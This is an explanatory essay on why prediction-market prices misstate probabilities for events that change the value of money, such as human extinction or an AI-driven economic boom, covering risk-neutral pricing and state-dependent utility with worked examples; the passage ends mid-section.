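# Markets on outcomes that change the value of money, from extinction to transformative AI

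## What does a prediction market price normally tell you?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade *event contracts*, which pay either a fixed sum, here one dollar, or nothing, depending on whether a stated event happens. A YES contract pays the dollar if the event happens, and a NO contract pays it if the event doesn't. Prices run between zero and a dollar, and most people read them as probabilities. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, says that a YES contract trading at $0.60 suggests a 60% chance that the event will happen.

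Reading the price as a probability works for most of what people bet on. It fails when the event would change what a dollar is worth, as human extinction, mass unemployment or an economic boom driven by artificial intelligence (AI) would. A dollar won by betting on human extinction would be useless, and the price of the bet reflects that as well as the chance of extinction. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will get the chance wrong, perhaps by a lot.

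Prediction markets were a minor business until recently. Exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, then 131 in 2021 and roughly 1,600 in 2025. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) reports that the two largest platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, passed $150 billion in combined lifetime trading in April 2026. It also notes that the *Wall Street Journal* now puts Polymarket prices in its headlines as percentages. CFTC staff interpret prices in the same way, writing in *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for public comment on new rules, that contract prices will reflect participants' aggregate beliefs about whether the events will occur.

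### How an event contract works

*Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a market on whether Argentina wins the 2026 football World Cup as an illustration. With YES at $0.31, it derives a 31% chance that Argentina wins and a 69% chance that it does not. The buyer of YES pays 31 cents, and someone else takes the other side by paying 69 cents for NO. Whoever turns out to be right collects the combined dollar, and the other gets nothing. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* describes its own matching of customers in these terms.

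On Polymarket, a trader can also create the pair without a partner. According to Polymarket's *How Positions Work*, the trader deposits one dollar token and receives one YES and one NO, while the platform holds the dollar as collateral. Anyone who owns both a YES and a NO can exchange them for a dollar at any time. After the event, the holder of the winning side can exchange it for the dollar.

This keeps the sum of the two prices close to one dollar. Suppose YES sold for 35 cents and NO for 70. A trader could split a dollar into a YES and a NO, sell both for $1.05 and keep five cents, and would repeat this until the extra supply brought the prices down. If the pair cost only 95 cents, the trader would buy both and merge them into a dollar.

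In practice, the quoted prices for YES and NO can add up to slightly more than a dollar. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of pricing on Kalshi, gives the example of a contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, a buyer could immediately get YES for 32 cents or NO for 72 cents, a total of $1.04. The extra four cents are the gap between what buyers pay to trade immediately and what buyers who are willing to wait offer. A trader who thought 32 cents was too much could offer to buy YES at 30 cents, which other traders would see as a chance to buy NO at 70. The YES and NO prices in each completed trade still add up to a dollar.

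### From belief to price

Suppose a trader thinks Argentina has a 40% chance, and YES costs 30 cents. The trader expects to make 70 cents four times in ten and lose 30 cents six times in ten. The average gain is 0.40 × 70 − 0.60 × 30 = 10 cents per contract, so the trader buys YES. A trader who thinks the chance is only 20% expects NO to win 80% of the time, and by the same calculation buys NO at 70 cents.

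Buying raises the price because it uses up the cheapest offers. In the inflation market, other traders were offering only $33.60 worth of YES at 32 cents, and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. A determined buyer keeps taking the cheapest offer left until the next one costs as much as the buyer thinks it is worth.

How much a trader buys on the way there depends on how much risk the trader will bear. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out the case of traders for whom every doubling of wealth brings the same gain in satisfaction, an assumption that economists call log utility. Such a trader buys this many contracts:

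wealth × (belief − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

If the trader has $1,000 and believes YES is 40% likely, they want about 476 YES contracts at 30 cents, which cost $143 in total. At 35 cents they want about 220. At 40 cents they want none, and above 40 cents they would rather hold NO.

If everyone in the market thinks the chance is 40%, a price of 30 cents cannot last, because everyone wants to buy YES and nobody wants to buy NO. The price settles only at 40 cents, where no one expects to gain by buying either one, so the price normally tells you the probability that traders assign to the outcome.

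### When traders disagree

In practice people trade largely because they disagree, which makes it less obvious whose probability the price represents. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) shows how loosely the price can be tied to traders' average belief. In its model, traders care only about their average winnings in dollars, so each one stakes everything on the side that looks cheap. At a price of 30 cents, a given sum buys more than twice as many YES contracts as NO contracts. The numbers of YES and NO contracts must match, so if all traders are equally rich, 30% of them must be on the YES side and 70% on the NO side. The price therefore shows that 30% of traders put the chance above 30%, but not how far above, or how far below the others put it. The average belief could be anywhere from 9% to 51%.

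Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote their paper as a reply to an earlier version of this argument. They found that the price exactly equals the average belief if traders have log utility and their beliefs are unrelated to their wealth. Under other common assumptions about risk, with beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, the two typically differed by a percentage point or less. They also examined the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and polls found that about 62% of the public thought Bush the likelier winner. For each pattern of beliefs and attitude to risk they tested, the average belief that fitted both facts was close to 55%. This is a favourable case, because they report that the fit is best near the middle of the price range and worst near zero and one dollar.

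Disagreement about an event's probability can move a price, and so can the changing value of money. To separate the two effects, we assume from here on that all traders agree on the probability. Any gap between the price and that probability must then come from something other than disagreement.

### How well the reading works for ordinary events

For everyday contracts, reading the price as a probability works fairly well. Bürgi and colleagues compared more than 300,000 Kalshi prices with what later happened and found that events occurred at roughly the rate the prices implied. Moshrefi examined about 23 million trades on American basketball, baseball and ice hockey games in 2026. Between four hours and half an hour before trading ended, hockey teams' prices matched how often they won, across the whole range from zero to a dollar.

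There are exceptions. In the last ten minutes of those hockey games, teams that traded at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Cheap contracts also do badly more generally. On Kalshi, people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, because the events happened less often than the prices suggested. At such low prices, an error of a cent or two can cause a large loss. For example, a contract that costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time loses 40% of the stake on average. This weakness matters for catastrophe markets, because a contract on an unlikely catastrophe would trade at similarly low prices.

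The good record also comes largely from short-term contracts on everyday events. Bürgi and colleagues looked at prices no more than ten days before a market closed, and the most common market length in their data was one day. Sports now make up more than 85% of trading on Kalshi. A hockey game ends the same evening and has no effect on traders' rent, wages or chances of living to collect their winnings. Accuracy on these contracts is poor evidence of accuracy on distant events that could kill traders or greatly change their finances.

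### What the argument takes for granted

Economists have long known that a market price can be read as a probability only under certain conditions. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists indifference to risk, a shared starting view among traders, competitive trading, no fees and enough people to trade with. Three more conditions usually go unmentioned because ordinary events meet them: winners can collect, a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens, and traders lose nothing by waiting to be paid.

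A *state* is one complete way the future could turn out, such as "Argentina wins and little else changes" or "extinction by 2040". The *marginal utility* of money is how much one more dollar is worth to a person in a given state. It is high for someone who has just lost a job and low for someone who has just sold a company. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects a trader's wealth only through the bet, which rules out differences like these. That assumption is close enough to true for the World Cup.

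Price is already a less reliable guide to probability in some financial markets. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* mentions a holder of bitcoin who buys a contract that pays if bitcoin falls below a certain level. The contract works as insurance. It pays a dollar when the holder has become poorer and needs the money more, so the holder may sensibly pay 35 cents for it while thinking the chance of a payout is 30%. If there are many such buyers and few people willing to sell to them cheaply, the price will settle above the probability that buyers and sellers all agree on.

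Extinction breaks the condition that winners can collect. Suppose a YES contract on human extinction by 2040 trades at 2 cents, and a trader believes the chance is 10%. By the calculation in the World Cup example, buying the contract would gain the trader 8 cents on average. But if the contract pays, the trader is dead, and so is anyone who might have inherited the money. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) points out that investors presumably place no value on payouts that follow human extinction. For a trader who plans to hold the contract to the end, 2 cents would therefore be too much even if the chance were 50%.

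People who bet on an AI-driven boom would be alive to collect their winnings, but the boom would change how much the money is worth to them. Such a boom is one form of *transformative AI*, which means AI that changes economic growth, the role of human work or human survival on a very large scale. (Andrews and Farboodi use a similar definition, a large and sustained impact on living standards.) Suppose a YES contract on a boom costs 30 cents, and a trader puts the chance at 40% but expects to be five times richer if the boom comes. The expected profit is 10 cents, but under log utility an extra dollar is worth only a fifth as much to the trader in a boom as it is without one. After that adjustment, the 40% chance of winning 70 cents is worth 5.6 cents, against 18 cents for the 60% chance of losing 30. The trader therefore doesn't buy, even though the price is well below their estimate of the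 probability. Someone with the same estimate who expects AI to take their job, and to have no share in the boom, could pay more than 40 cents because they would need the money more if the boom came.

What a price tells you depends heavily on the *stake unit*, which is what the bet is paid in. Kalshi and Polymarket settle in dollars or in tokens that stand for dollars. Two people could also bet in inflation-adjusted dollars, company shares or bitcoin, each of which could gain or lose value differently in a boom. A bet for one share in a company that does very well out of AI would differ from a bet for one dollar, even if the questions were identically worded.

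A contract that runs for ten years can break the condition about waiting. Suppose every trader is certain that an event will not happen, and savings elsewhere earn 4% a year. Sixty-eight cents put into savings today will grow to about a dollar in ten years, so nobody should pay more than 68 cents for a NO contract that pays a dollar then. Anyone who read that price as a probability would conclude that the event had a 32% chance of happening. Polymarket lets holders sell at any time before the outcome, but a buyer will want the same annual discount for the years that are left. The effect also appears over much shorter periods. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) found that NO stayed at around 96 cents for months on Polymarket's question "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?"

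## Why does a price mix probability with the value of money?

Someone who puts the chance of an AI-driven boom at 40% may still refuse to pay 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens, because the winnings would arrive when extra money was least useful to them. Generalizing this reasoning gives an exact relation between a contract's price and the probability traders assign to the event.

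### Where a trader stops buying

Suppose a YES contract costs q dollars and pays out soon enough that nobody minds the wait. One more contract makes its buyer 1 − q dollars richer if the event happens and q dollars poorer if it doesn't. How much those dollars matter depends on the marginal utility of money in each state. Let p be the *real-world probability*, which is how likely traders judge the event to be. On average, the extra contract brings a gain and a loss in utility:

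- gain: p × (1 − q) × marginal utility if the event happens
- loss: (1 − p) × q × marginal utility if it doesn't

The trader keeps buying while the gain is larger, and prefers NO if the loss is larger. Buying stops where the two are equal, which happens when

q ÷ (1 − q) = k × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here k is the *money-value ratio*, the marginal utility of a dollar if the event happens divided by its marginal utility if it doesn't. The fraction p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of the event, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one to four. The odds implied by the price are therefore the real odds multiplied by k.

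Cochrane's finance textbook chapter *Consumption-Based Model and Overview* derives the prices of shares, bonds and options from the same stopping rule. Economists call q the *risk-neutral probability*. Nau and McCardle (1991) explain in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* that the name refers to a person who cares only about average winnings. Such a person would consider the price fair if they believed the probability was q, but real traders may believe it is quite different.

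If traders put the chance at 20% and a dollar would be worth the same after the event (k = 1), the price is 20 cents. At the same 20% chance, the price is about 6 cents if a dollar would be worth a quarter as much after the event, and 50 cents if it would be worth four times as much.

| Real-world probability | Price if k = 1/4 | Price if k = 1 | Price if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 cents | 1 cent | 3.9 cents |
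| 5% | 1.3 cents | 5 cents | 17 cents |
| 20% | 5.9 cents | 20 cents | 50 cents |
| 50% | 20 cents | 50 cents | 80 cents |
| 80% | 50 cents | 80 cents | 94 cents |

For unlikely events, the price is close to k × p, so a k of 4 makes the event look almost four times as likely as traders think it is. The error in cents is largest for mid-range probabilities. When k is 4, a contract on an event with a one-in-three chance sells for 67 cents instead of 33.

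A whole market ends up at these prices if its traders are alike. If they all put the chance at 20% and have a k of 4, they all want to buy YES as insurance until the price reaches 50 cents, even though they still think the chance is 20%.

The trader who expects to be five times richer in a boom has a k of 1/5 under log utility. With a 40% chance of a boom, that trader stops buying at about 12 cents. The bitcoin holder who pays 35 cents for a 30% chance of a payout needs a k of only about 1.26, meaning a dollar is worth about a quarter more to them after bitcoin has fallen.

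### Getting the probability back

Turning the formula around gives the real-world probability for any price and any assumed k:

p = q ÷ (q + k × (1 − q))

If a contract trades at 10 cents and k is 1, traders think the chance is 10%. If k is 1/4, they think it is 31%, and if k is 4, they think it is under 3%. A reader who knows only the price can't tell which of these probabilities traders have in mind. Whether a trader's other bets could reveal k is a separate problem. If k is zero, as it plausibly is for extinction, the price is zero at every probability below 100%, so the probability can't be recovered from the price.

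Changes in a price are easier to interpret than its level if k stays constant. If k is 1/4 and the price rises from 1 cent to 2, the probability rises from 3.9% to 7.5%, so it roughly doubles too. But news about an event often changes both how likely people think it is and how bad or lucrative they expect it to be, which also changes k.

### What a dollar buys, and how much that matters

A dollar can lose value because prices have risen, or because its owner has less need of what it buys. Cochrane's equations keep these apart, and k splits the same way:

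k = (what a dollar buys if the event happens ÷ what it buys if not) × (how much those goods matter if the event happens ÷ how much they matter if not)

Suppose an event would double all prices, wages and savings. A dollar would buy half as much, so the first part is 1/2. People could afford the same things as before, so the second part is 1. If the event has a 20% chance, a contract on it would trade at 11 cents.

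An exchange can remove this error by paying winners in inflation-adjusted dollars, so that the payout always buys what a dollar buys today. The contract's price would then return to 20% of the combined price of a YES and a NO.

Adjusting for inflation doesn't correct for the second part, how much each purchase matters. Suppose a war would raise prices by 25% and halve what people can afford. A dollar would buy 80% as much as in peacetime, but under log utility each purchase would matter twice as much, so k is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6. If the chance of war is 20%, an ordinary contract trades at 29 cents. An inflation-adjusted one trades at 33 cents, further from the true 20%, because inflation offsets part of the error in the ordinary contract's price.

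The second part is also easy to confuse with how bad the event is. Cochrane's *Financial Markets and the Real Economy* describes the value of money as how much happier you would be if you found a dollar on the street, and compares it to hunger. An event could make everyone miserable without making them hungrier in this sense. If a beloved public figure died, many people would grieve, but an extra dollar would help them about as much as before. Catastrophes raise k when they leave people short of things that money can still buy.

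### Putting a number on k

Economists usually estimate the second part from *consumption*, which is what people spend on goods and services after allowing for inflation. In the standard model, marginal utility is consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. A higher γ means that an extra dollar loses its value faster as a person gets richer. With the price level held fixed, this gives

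k = (consumption if the event happens ÷ consumption if it doesn't)^(−γ)

With log utility, where γ is 1, an event that halves consumption has a k of 2, and one that doubles it has a k of 1/2. With γ at 2, the value Andrews and Farboodi assume when they turn bond yields into growth forecasts, the two values of k are 4 and 1/4. With γ at 3, they are 8 and 1/8.

The formula also explains why most contracts don't have this problem. If an event would lower consumption by 1% and γ is 2, then k is 1.02. If the event has a 20% chance, the contract trades at 20.3 cents, and trading costs would hide the 0.3-cent gap.

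It is unclear how far to trust these numbers, because the model has a poor record of explaining real prices. Over fifty years, American shares earned about 9% a year after inflation, while Treasury bills earned about 1%. Consumption was so steady over that period that shares shouldn't have seemed very risky, and Cochrane finds that the model can explain the gap only if γ is about 50. In *Applying the Basic Model*, another chapter of the textbook, he tries to explain the average returns on ten groups of shares sorted by company size. The best fit needs a γ of 241, and even then the errors are about as large as the differences between the groups' average returns.

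If γ were 50, a 1% fall in consumption would give a k of 1.65, and a 20% chance would trade at 29 cents. The price of a contract on even a mild recession would then be a badly misleading estimate of its probability. Cochrane allows that people may be much more risk averse than economists thought, but also that shareholders may have been lucky or that the model may be wrong. A k calculated from consumption is best treated as a rough guide to the direction and size of the gap between price and probability. The stopping rule doesn't depend on this estimate, because it requires only that money have some marginal utility in each state.

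### Whose value of money counts

Few events affect everyone equally. Suppose two traders both think the price of oil has a 40% chance of doubling. One is an airline pilot who would have $50,000 to spend in normal times and $25,000 if oil doubled. The other owns an oil well and would have $50,000 in normal times and $150,000 if oil doubled. Under log utility, the pilot's k is 2 and the owner's is 1/3. The pilot would pay up to 57 cents for a first YES contract on oil doubling, and the owner would sell one for as little as 18 cents.

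The pilot and the owner both have good reason to trade, and trading changes both ratios. Each contract the pilot buys from the owner makes the pilot richer if oil doubles and poorer if it doesn't, which lowers the pilot's k and raises the owner's. If they can trade as much as they like at a single price, that price is about 28 cents, and the pilot buys roughly 52,000 contracts. Both then have a k of 0.57, the value the formula gives for their combined spending of $100,000 in normal times and $175,000 if oil doubles.

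Nau and McCardle compare this to heat flowing between objects until their temperatures match. Their account also covers traders who disagree. A trader with a low p and a high k can end up at the same q as one with a high p and a low k, and then neither has a reason to keep trading.

When people can trade freely, the price depends on how the event changes everyone's combined resources. Cochrane makes this point in the chapter *Contingent Claims Markets*, where losses that fall on one person can be spread so thinly that they barely affect prices. Fire insurance comes close to this. A family whose house burns down needs money badly, so its k is high. But fires destroy a few houses at a time, and an insurer with thousands of customers can pay for them without becoming much poorer. Competition between such insurers can keep the price near the real odds plus running costs. A disaster that strikes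 the whole country leaves no group rich enough to insure everyone else at the real odds.

Trading in actual markets is much less free than this. The pilot would have to put up about $14,000, and many people who stand to lose from an event have no spare money to bet with. The k in a price is then closer to the k of the people who do trade.

### The general formula

Cochrane also gives a version that works for any asset:

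price = expected value of (m × payoff)

The term m is the *stochastic discount factor*, a weight that converts a dollar in each future state into its price today. It is called stochastic, or random, because the weight depends on which state occurs, and nobody knows that in advance. For an individual trader, m is the marginal utility of a dollar in a future state divided by its marginal utility now, reduced slightly for impatience.

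Suppose there are three possible states next year and the interest rate is zero. For each state, traders can buy a claim that pays a dollar in that state and nothing in the others.

| State | Real-world probability | Price of a $1 claim | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 5% | 10 cents | 2.00 |
| Mild recession | 25% | 27 cents | 1.08 |
| No downturn | 70% | 63 cents | 0.90 |

Each price is the probability multiplied by m. A contract on "any downturn" pays in a depression or a recession, so it costs 37 cents, although traders put the chance at 30%. With the same weights, a share that would be worth $40 in a depression, $80 in a recession and $100 otherwise costs $88.60, although its average value next year is $92. Buyers demand this discount because the share does worst when they most need the money.

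The ratio k is the value of m if the event happens, divided by its average value if it doesn't. For the depression claim, k is 2.00 ÷ 0.947, or about 2.1. Putting 2.1 and 5% into the earlier formula gives the price of 10 cents. Interest would make every m slightly smaller, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. In theory, that lowers the YES and NO prices by the same proportion and doesn't change k. Prediction exchanges keep the two prices adding up to a dollar, so the wait for the payout distorts their prices in a different way.

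The economist Kenneth Arrow presented the idea of a claim on a single state in Paris in 1952, and it appeared in English in *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* (Arrow, 1964). Arrow wanted to know how people could insure themselves against every possible future. A separate market for each good in each state would be enough, but 1,000 goods and 100 states would require 100,000 markets. Arrow showed that 1,100 would be enough, with 100 for claims that each pay money in one state and 1,000 for the goods, which people buy with that money once they know which state has occurred.

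In Arrow's model, each person has their own probabilities, and prices serve to move risk to whoever can best bear it, not to forecast. The model also contains the first part of k. The price today of a good delivered in a given state equals the price of a claim that pays one dollar in that state, multiplied by what the good will cost there. If people expect bread to be expensive in a war, they expect a claim that pays a dollar in a war to buy less bread.

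Duffie (2002), in *Intertemporal Asset Pricing Theory*, credits Gérard Debreu with developing the same framework in 1953, and economists now speak of Arrow–Debreu prices. Harrison and Kreps (1979) took the next large step in *Martingales and arbitrage in multiperiod securities markets*. Duffie (1994), in *Martingales, Arbitrage, and Portfolio Choice*, credits them with the more or less definitive form of the method that replaces real-world probabilities with risk-neutral ones. This method lets economists use the general formula without knowing anyone's utility function, provided they assume that the market offers no *arbitrage*, meaning a trade that costs nothing, can't lose money and might make some.

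Andrews and Farboodi add that this holds even when traders can't buy a claim on every state, although more than one set of weights may then fit the same prices. That is typical of large, unusual risks. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) lists AI risk and the events in prediction markets among the risks that people can only partly insure against, and describes a single correct set of risk-neutral probabilities as unrealistic for them. A new event contract helps by adding a price for one more future event.

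### Why arbitrage doesn't correct the price

Traders close gaps between the prices of related contracts, but not necessarily the gap between a price and the real-world probability. If the "any downturn" contract sold for 35 cents while the depression and recession claims together sold for 37 cents, a trader could buy the first, sell the other two, and keep two cents whatever happened.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a person's betting prices are safe from arbitrage exactly when they obey the laws of probability, as Nau and McCardle recount. The prices can't be negative, the prices for an event and its opposite add up to a dollar, and the price for "either A or B" is the sum of their prices when A and B can't both happen.

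The prices 10, 27 and 63 cents pass all these tests, but so does any other set of positive prices that adds up to a dollar, such as 5, 25 and 70 cents. Arbitrage makes prices behave like probabilities, but it doesn't make them match the probabilities that people believe.

Suppose a trader buys NO at 50 cents in the 50-cent contract on an event with a 20% chance. The trader has an 80% chance of winning 50 cents and a 20% chance of losing 50 cents, for an average profit of 30 cents. But the loss comes when each cent is worth four times as much. The average gain in utility is 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the average loss is 0.2 × 50 × 4 = 40. Nobody in this market wants to take on more of this risk, even though the trade makes money on average.

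Someone whose own finances didn't depend on the event would take the trade, and enough such people would pull the price towards 20 cents. Insurers hold down the price of fire cover in this way, and it is the best reason to trust prices on events that hurt only a few people. As events get larger, there are fewer such traders, and eventually none. Traders also can't average out the risk over many bets, as they could with hundreds of hockey games, because they can bet on a civilisational catastrophe only once.

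Comparing one market with another is a similarly limited test of consistency. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (Portnaya, 2026) compares Polymarket's prices for bitcoin reaching certain levels with values derived from bitcoin options on the exchange Binance. Both sets of prices are risk-neutral. If bitcoin holders pay extra for protection against a crash, they can do so in both markets, and the two prices can agree perfectly while both overstate the chance of a crash.

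For some decisions, the risk-neutral probability is more useful than the actual probability, even though it doesn't measure how likely the event is. Suppose a town can spend a dollar per resident on flood defences that would save each of them three dollars in a flood, and the chance of a flood is 20%. The average saving is 60 cents, less than the dollar spent. But if a dollar would be worth four times as much after a flood, a contract that pays a dollar in a flood would be priced at 50 cents. Weighted by that price, the three-dollar saving is worth $1.50, more than the defences cost. *Contingent Claims Markets* suggests that people who give high probabilities for plane crashes may be reporting this kind of number, which already reflects how bad the outcome would be. *Misspecified Recovery* (2014) notes that some economists want policymakers to use risk-neutral probabilities for the same reason.

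### Why small bets don't help

A common reply is that this matters only for large bets. A commenter on the forum post *money ≠ value* argues that most bets are a small part of what people own, and on that scale an extra dollar is worth about the same as the one before it. De Finetti relied on a similar assumption.

The event changes the value of money whether or not anyone bets, so keeping bets small doesn't remove the distortion. Take a trader with γ at 2 who would have $50,000 to spend in normal times and $25,000 if the event happened. An extra dollar would be worth four times as much to them if the event happened, so k is 4. After the trader buys a single contract at 50 cents, k is 3.9998. In the stopping rule, the number of contracts multiplies the gain and the loss equally and cancels out, so the gap between price and probability is practically the same for a one-cent bet as for a hundred-dollar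 bet.

Large bets would do more to reduce the problem. If this trader could buy 25,000 contracts at 20 cents, they would have $45,000 whether or not the event happened, and k would be 1. But someone would have to sell them the contracts, and if the event makes everyone poorer, there won't be enough sellers at that price.

Kadane and Winkler (1987) showed in *De Finetti’s Methods of Elicitation* that small stakes are enough only if the bettor's fortune, apart from the bet, is independent of the event. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, they examined lotteries, promissory notes and scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for the accuracy of a stated probability. A person's other stakes in the event can distort the answers under all three methods, so replacing the market with a questionnaire that pays for accuracy doesn't remove k.

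## Can bets alone reveal what someone believes?

A reader who knows k can turn a price into a probability. But the reader can't learn k by watching the same person make more bets if that person has no influence on the event. Decision theorists have argued about this problem for over fifty years.

### A man betting on his wife's operation

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that seemed to show how to infer a person's beliefs from their choices. If their choices among bets obey certain rules of consistency, then one set of probabilities and one scale of utility account for all of them. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote privately to Savage with a problem about a man whose wife may die, and the letter was published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*.

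Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines the case of Mrs Smith, who needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she may decide whether to go ahead based on his opinion. She asks a decision theorist to find out what he believes by offering him bets.

Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife's operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, but would get half as much out of any sum of money if she died. A dollar on success is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, and a dollar on failure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A dollar he keeps either way is worth the sum of these, 0.75, so he will pay up to 67 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if she lives and up to 33 cents for one that pays a dollar if she dies. The decision theorist tells Mrs Smith that her husband thinks she has a 67% chance of surviving, when he thinks she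 has a 50% chance.

Nothing in his bets exposes the mistake, because people with quite different beliefs would bet in exactly the same way:

| Believed chance that the operation fails | Value of a dollar if it fails, compared with if it succeeds | Price they would pay for $1 on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 times | 33 cents |
| 33% | the same | 33 cents |
| 50% | a half | 33 cents |
| 90% | one eighteenth | 33 cents |

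The appeal of a bet depends on the probability of each state multiplied by the value of the payment in that state. If you double the probability of a state relative to the others and halve the value of money in it, every bet is exactly as attractive as before. Any probability between zero and 100% therefore fits Mr Smith's bets, given a suitable value of money in that state. Economists call preferences like his *state-dependent utility*, meaning the same payment is worth more in some states than in others.

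More elaborate bets don't help. The decision theorist could offer him $50 for certain or a coin toss for $100, with either payable only if his wife dies. His choice would show how he compares larger and smaller sums after her death, but not how he compares any of them with the same sum if she lives. To show that, he would have to choose between a payment if she dies and a payment if she lives, and that choice would again depend on how likely he thinks each outcome is.

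Grief could also change the value of money in other ways. Suppose Mr Smith would become so cautious after his wife's death that sums would be worth only their square root to him, so $100 would be worth 10. He thinks her death is 50% likely and a full recovery within a week is 10% likely. For a $100 prize he would rather bet on the quick recovery, because 10% of 100 is more than 50% of 10. For a $9 prize he would rather bet on her death, because 50% of 3 is more than 10% of 9. Switching bets when the prize changes breaks one of Savage's rules, so the decision theorist would at least notice that something was wrong. The theorist would also notice a problem if Mr Smith would turn to prayer after her death and prefer to have less money. He would then rather bet on something impossible than on her death, because he could never win the impossible bet.

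A devastated husband, to whom no sum would matter after his wife's death, is harder to detect. He would obey all of Savage's rules and pay nothing for a bet on failure, exactly like a man who is certain that his wife will live. The theorem would therefore give failure a probability of zero, even if he thought it was 50% likely. His k is zero, as a trader's plausibly is for extinction.

Baccelli concludes that the only safe inference from bets is that someone willing to give up something, however small, for a bet on an event must think the event has some chance of happening. Savage got a single probability by assuming that money has the same value in every state. Estimating k from consumption relies on a weaker version of that assumption, that people with the same standard of living value an extra dollar equally whatever else has happened. This assumption may often be reasonable, but bets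 can't test it.

### Savage's reply

In Baccelli's account, Savage answered that the outcomes in the story needed a fuller description. The complete outcomes for Mr Smith are "$50 and she lives" and "$50 and she dies", not just "$50", and each has a fixed value for him. Described this way, an outcome's value never depends on the state, because the outcome already includes the state.

Savage's method needs bets that give the same outcome in different states. Here it would need a bet that delivers "$50 and she lives" even if she dies. No bookmaker could offer that, and it is hard to say what accepting it would mean. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* finds the same problem in the theory generally and considers three ways of handling such incoherent bets, each of which limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility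 on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) makes the related point that it is senseless to assume the same outcomes are available in every state when one of the risks is death.

In *States and Contingencies*, Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues describe a trade-off behind this. A model is more powerful when its states settle every uncertainty, but it may then rely on choices that nobody could observe. They suggest using broader "contingencies", which leave some things open and let people make actual choices. This would keep Mr Smith's bets realistic, but "she dies" could itself be a contingency, and his money would still be worth less if she died.

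Baccelli also objects that Savage's description rules out state-dependent utility by definition. Insurance economists routinely assume that people's health affects how much they value money, and they need a theory in which that assumption can be true or false.

### One person, two currencies

The same problem can arise without grief. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, give an example with two states and two currencies, dollars and francs. A franc is worth $0.50 in state 1 and $2 in state 2. A person has to choose which of two bills to pay, and at first thinks the states are equally likely.

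| Bill | State 1 | State 2 | Average at 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in dollars | $0.50 | $2.00 | $1.25 |
| B, in dollars | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| A, in francs | 1 franc | 1 franc | 1 franc |
| B, in francs | 2 francs | 0.5 francs | 1.25 francs |

B looks cheaper when the person counts in dollars, and A looks cheaper in francs, although the bills are worth the same as before in each state. The person's mistake is using 50% with both currencies.

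Suppose a consistent person uses 50% for bets in dollars. They would pay 50 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in state 2. A contract that pays one franc in state 2 delivers something worth $2 there, so it is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1 to them today. A franc delivered whichever state occurs is worth 0.5 × $0.50 + 0.5 × $2 = $1.25, so the contract is worth 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 francs. An observer would infer a 50% chance of state 2 from the person's dollar bets and an 80% chance from their franc bets, even though the person hasn't changed their mind or made a mistake. With 80% for state 2, bill B costs an average of 0.8 francs and A costs 1 franc, so they now choose B in both currencies.

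The general rule follows from the same steps. If q is the probability that someone's bets reveal in the old stake unit, a claim on one new unit if the event happens is worth q × (value of the new unit if it happens), measured in old units. A claim on one new unit if it doesn't happen is worth (1 − q) × (value of the new unit if it doesn't). Dividing one by the other gives the odds in the new unit:

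odds in the new unit = odds in the old unit × (value of the new unit if the event happens ÷ its value if it doesn't)

In the example, the odds go from 1 to 1 × (2 ÷ 0.5) = 4, a probability of 80%. The formula for k is the same rule applied to a change from units of utility to dollars.

Ordinary movements in exchange rates have a much smaller effect. In another of Schervish and colleagues' examples, a dollar is worth €0.75 in one state and €0.65 in the other. Someone who gives each state 50% when betting in euros would give the first about 54% when betting in dollars. Even so, ignoring the difference leads to a contradiction. On average a dollar is worth €0.70, so the person would treat $1 and €0.70 as equally good. They would then be indifferent between a dollar and a ticket that pays $1 in the first state and €0.70 in the second. But the ticket is better, because it pays the same in the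 first state and five euro cents more in the second.

There is no mathematical reason to prefer one currency over another as the measure of a person's true probability. Schervish and colleagues prove that for any stake unit there is exactly one probability under which that unit has the same value in every state, and that all these probabilities lead to the same decisions if people use them correctly. Betting in many currencies shows how their values compare with each other in each state, but not which of them, if any, is equally useful to the person in every state.

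Even different amounts of the same currency can act as different stake units. The cautious Mr Smith, who gives failure a 50% chance, would seem to give it 25% in bets for $9 and 9% in bets for $100. Schervish and colleagues avoid this complication by working mainly with currencies in which doubling the amount always doubles its value.

### Experts with other stakes in the event

A person's finances can mislead an observer as badly as grief can, as Kadane and Winkler found in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*.

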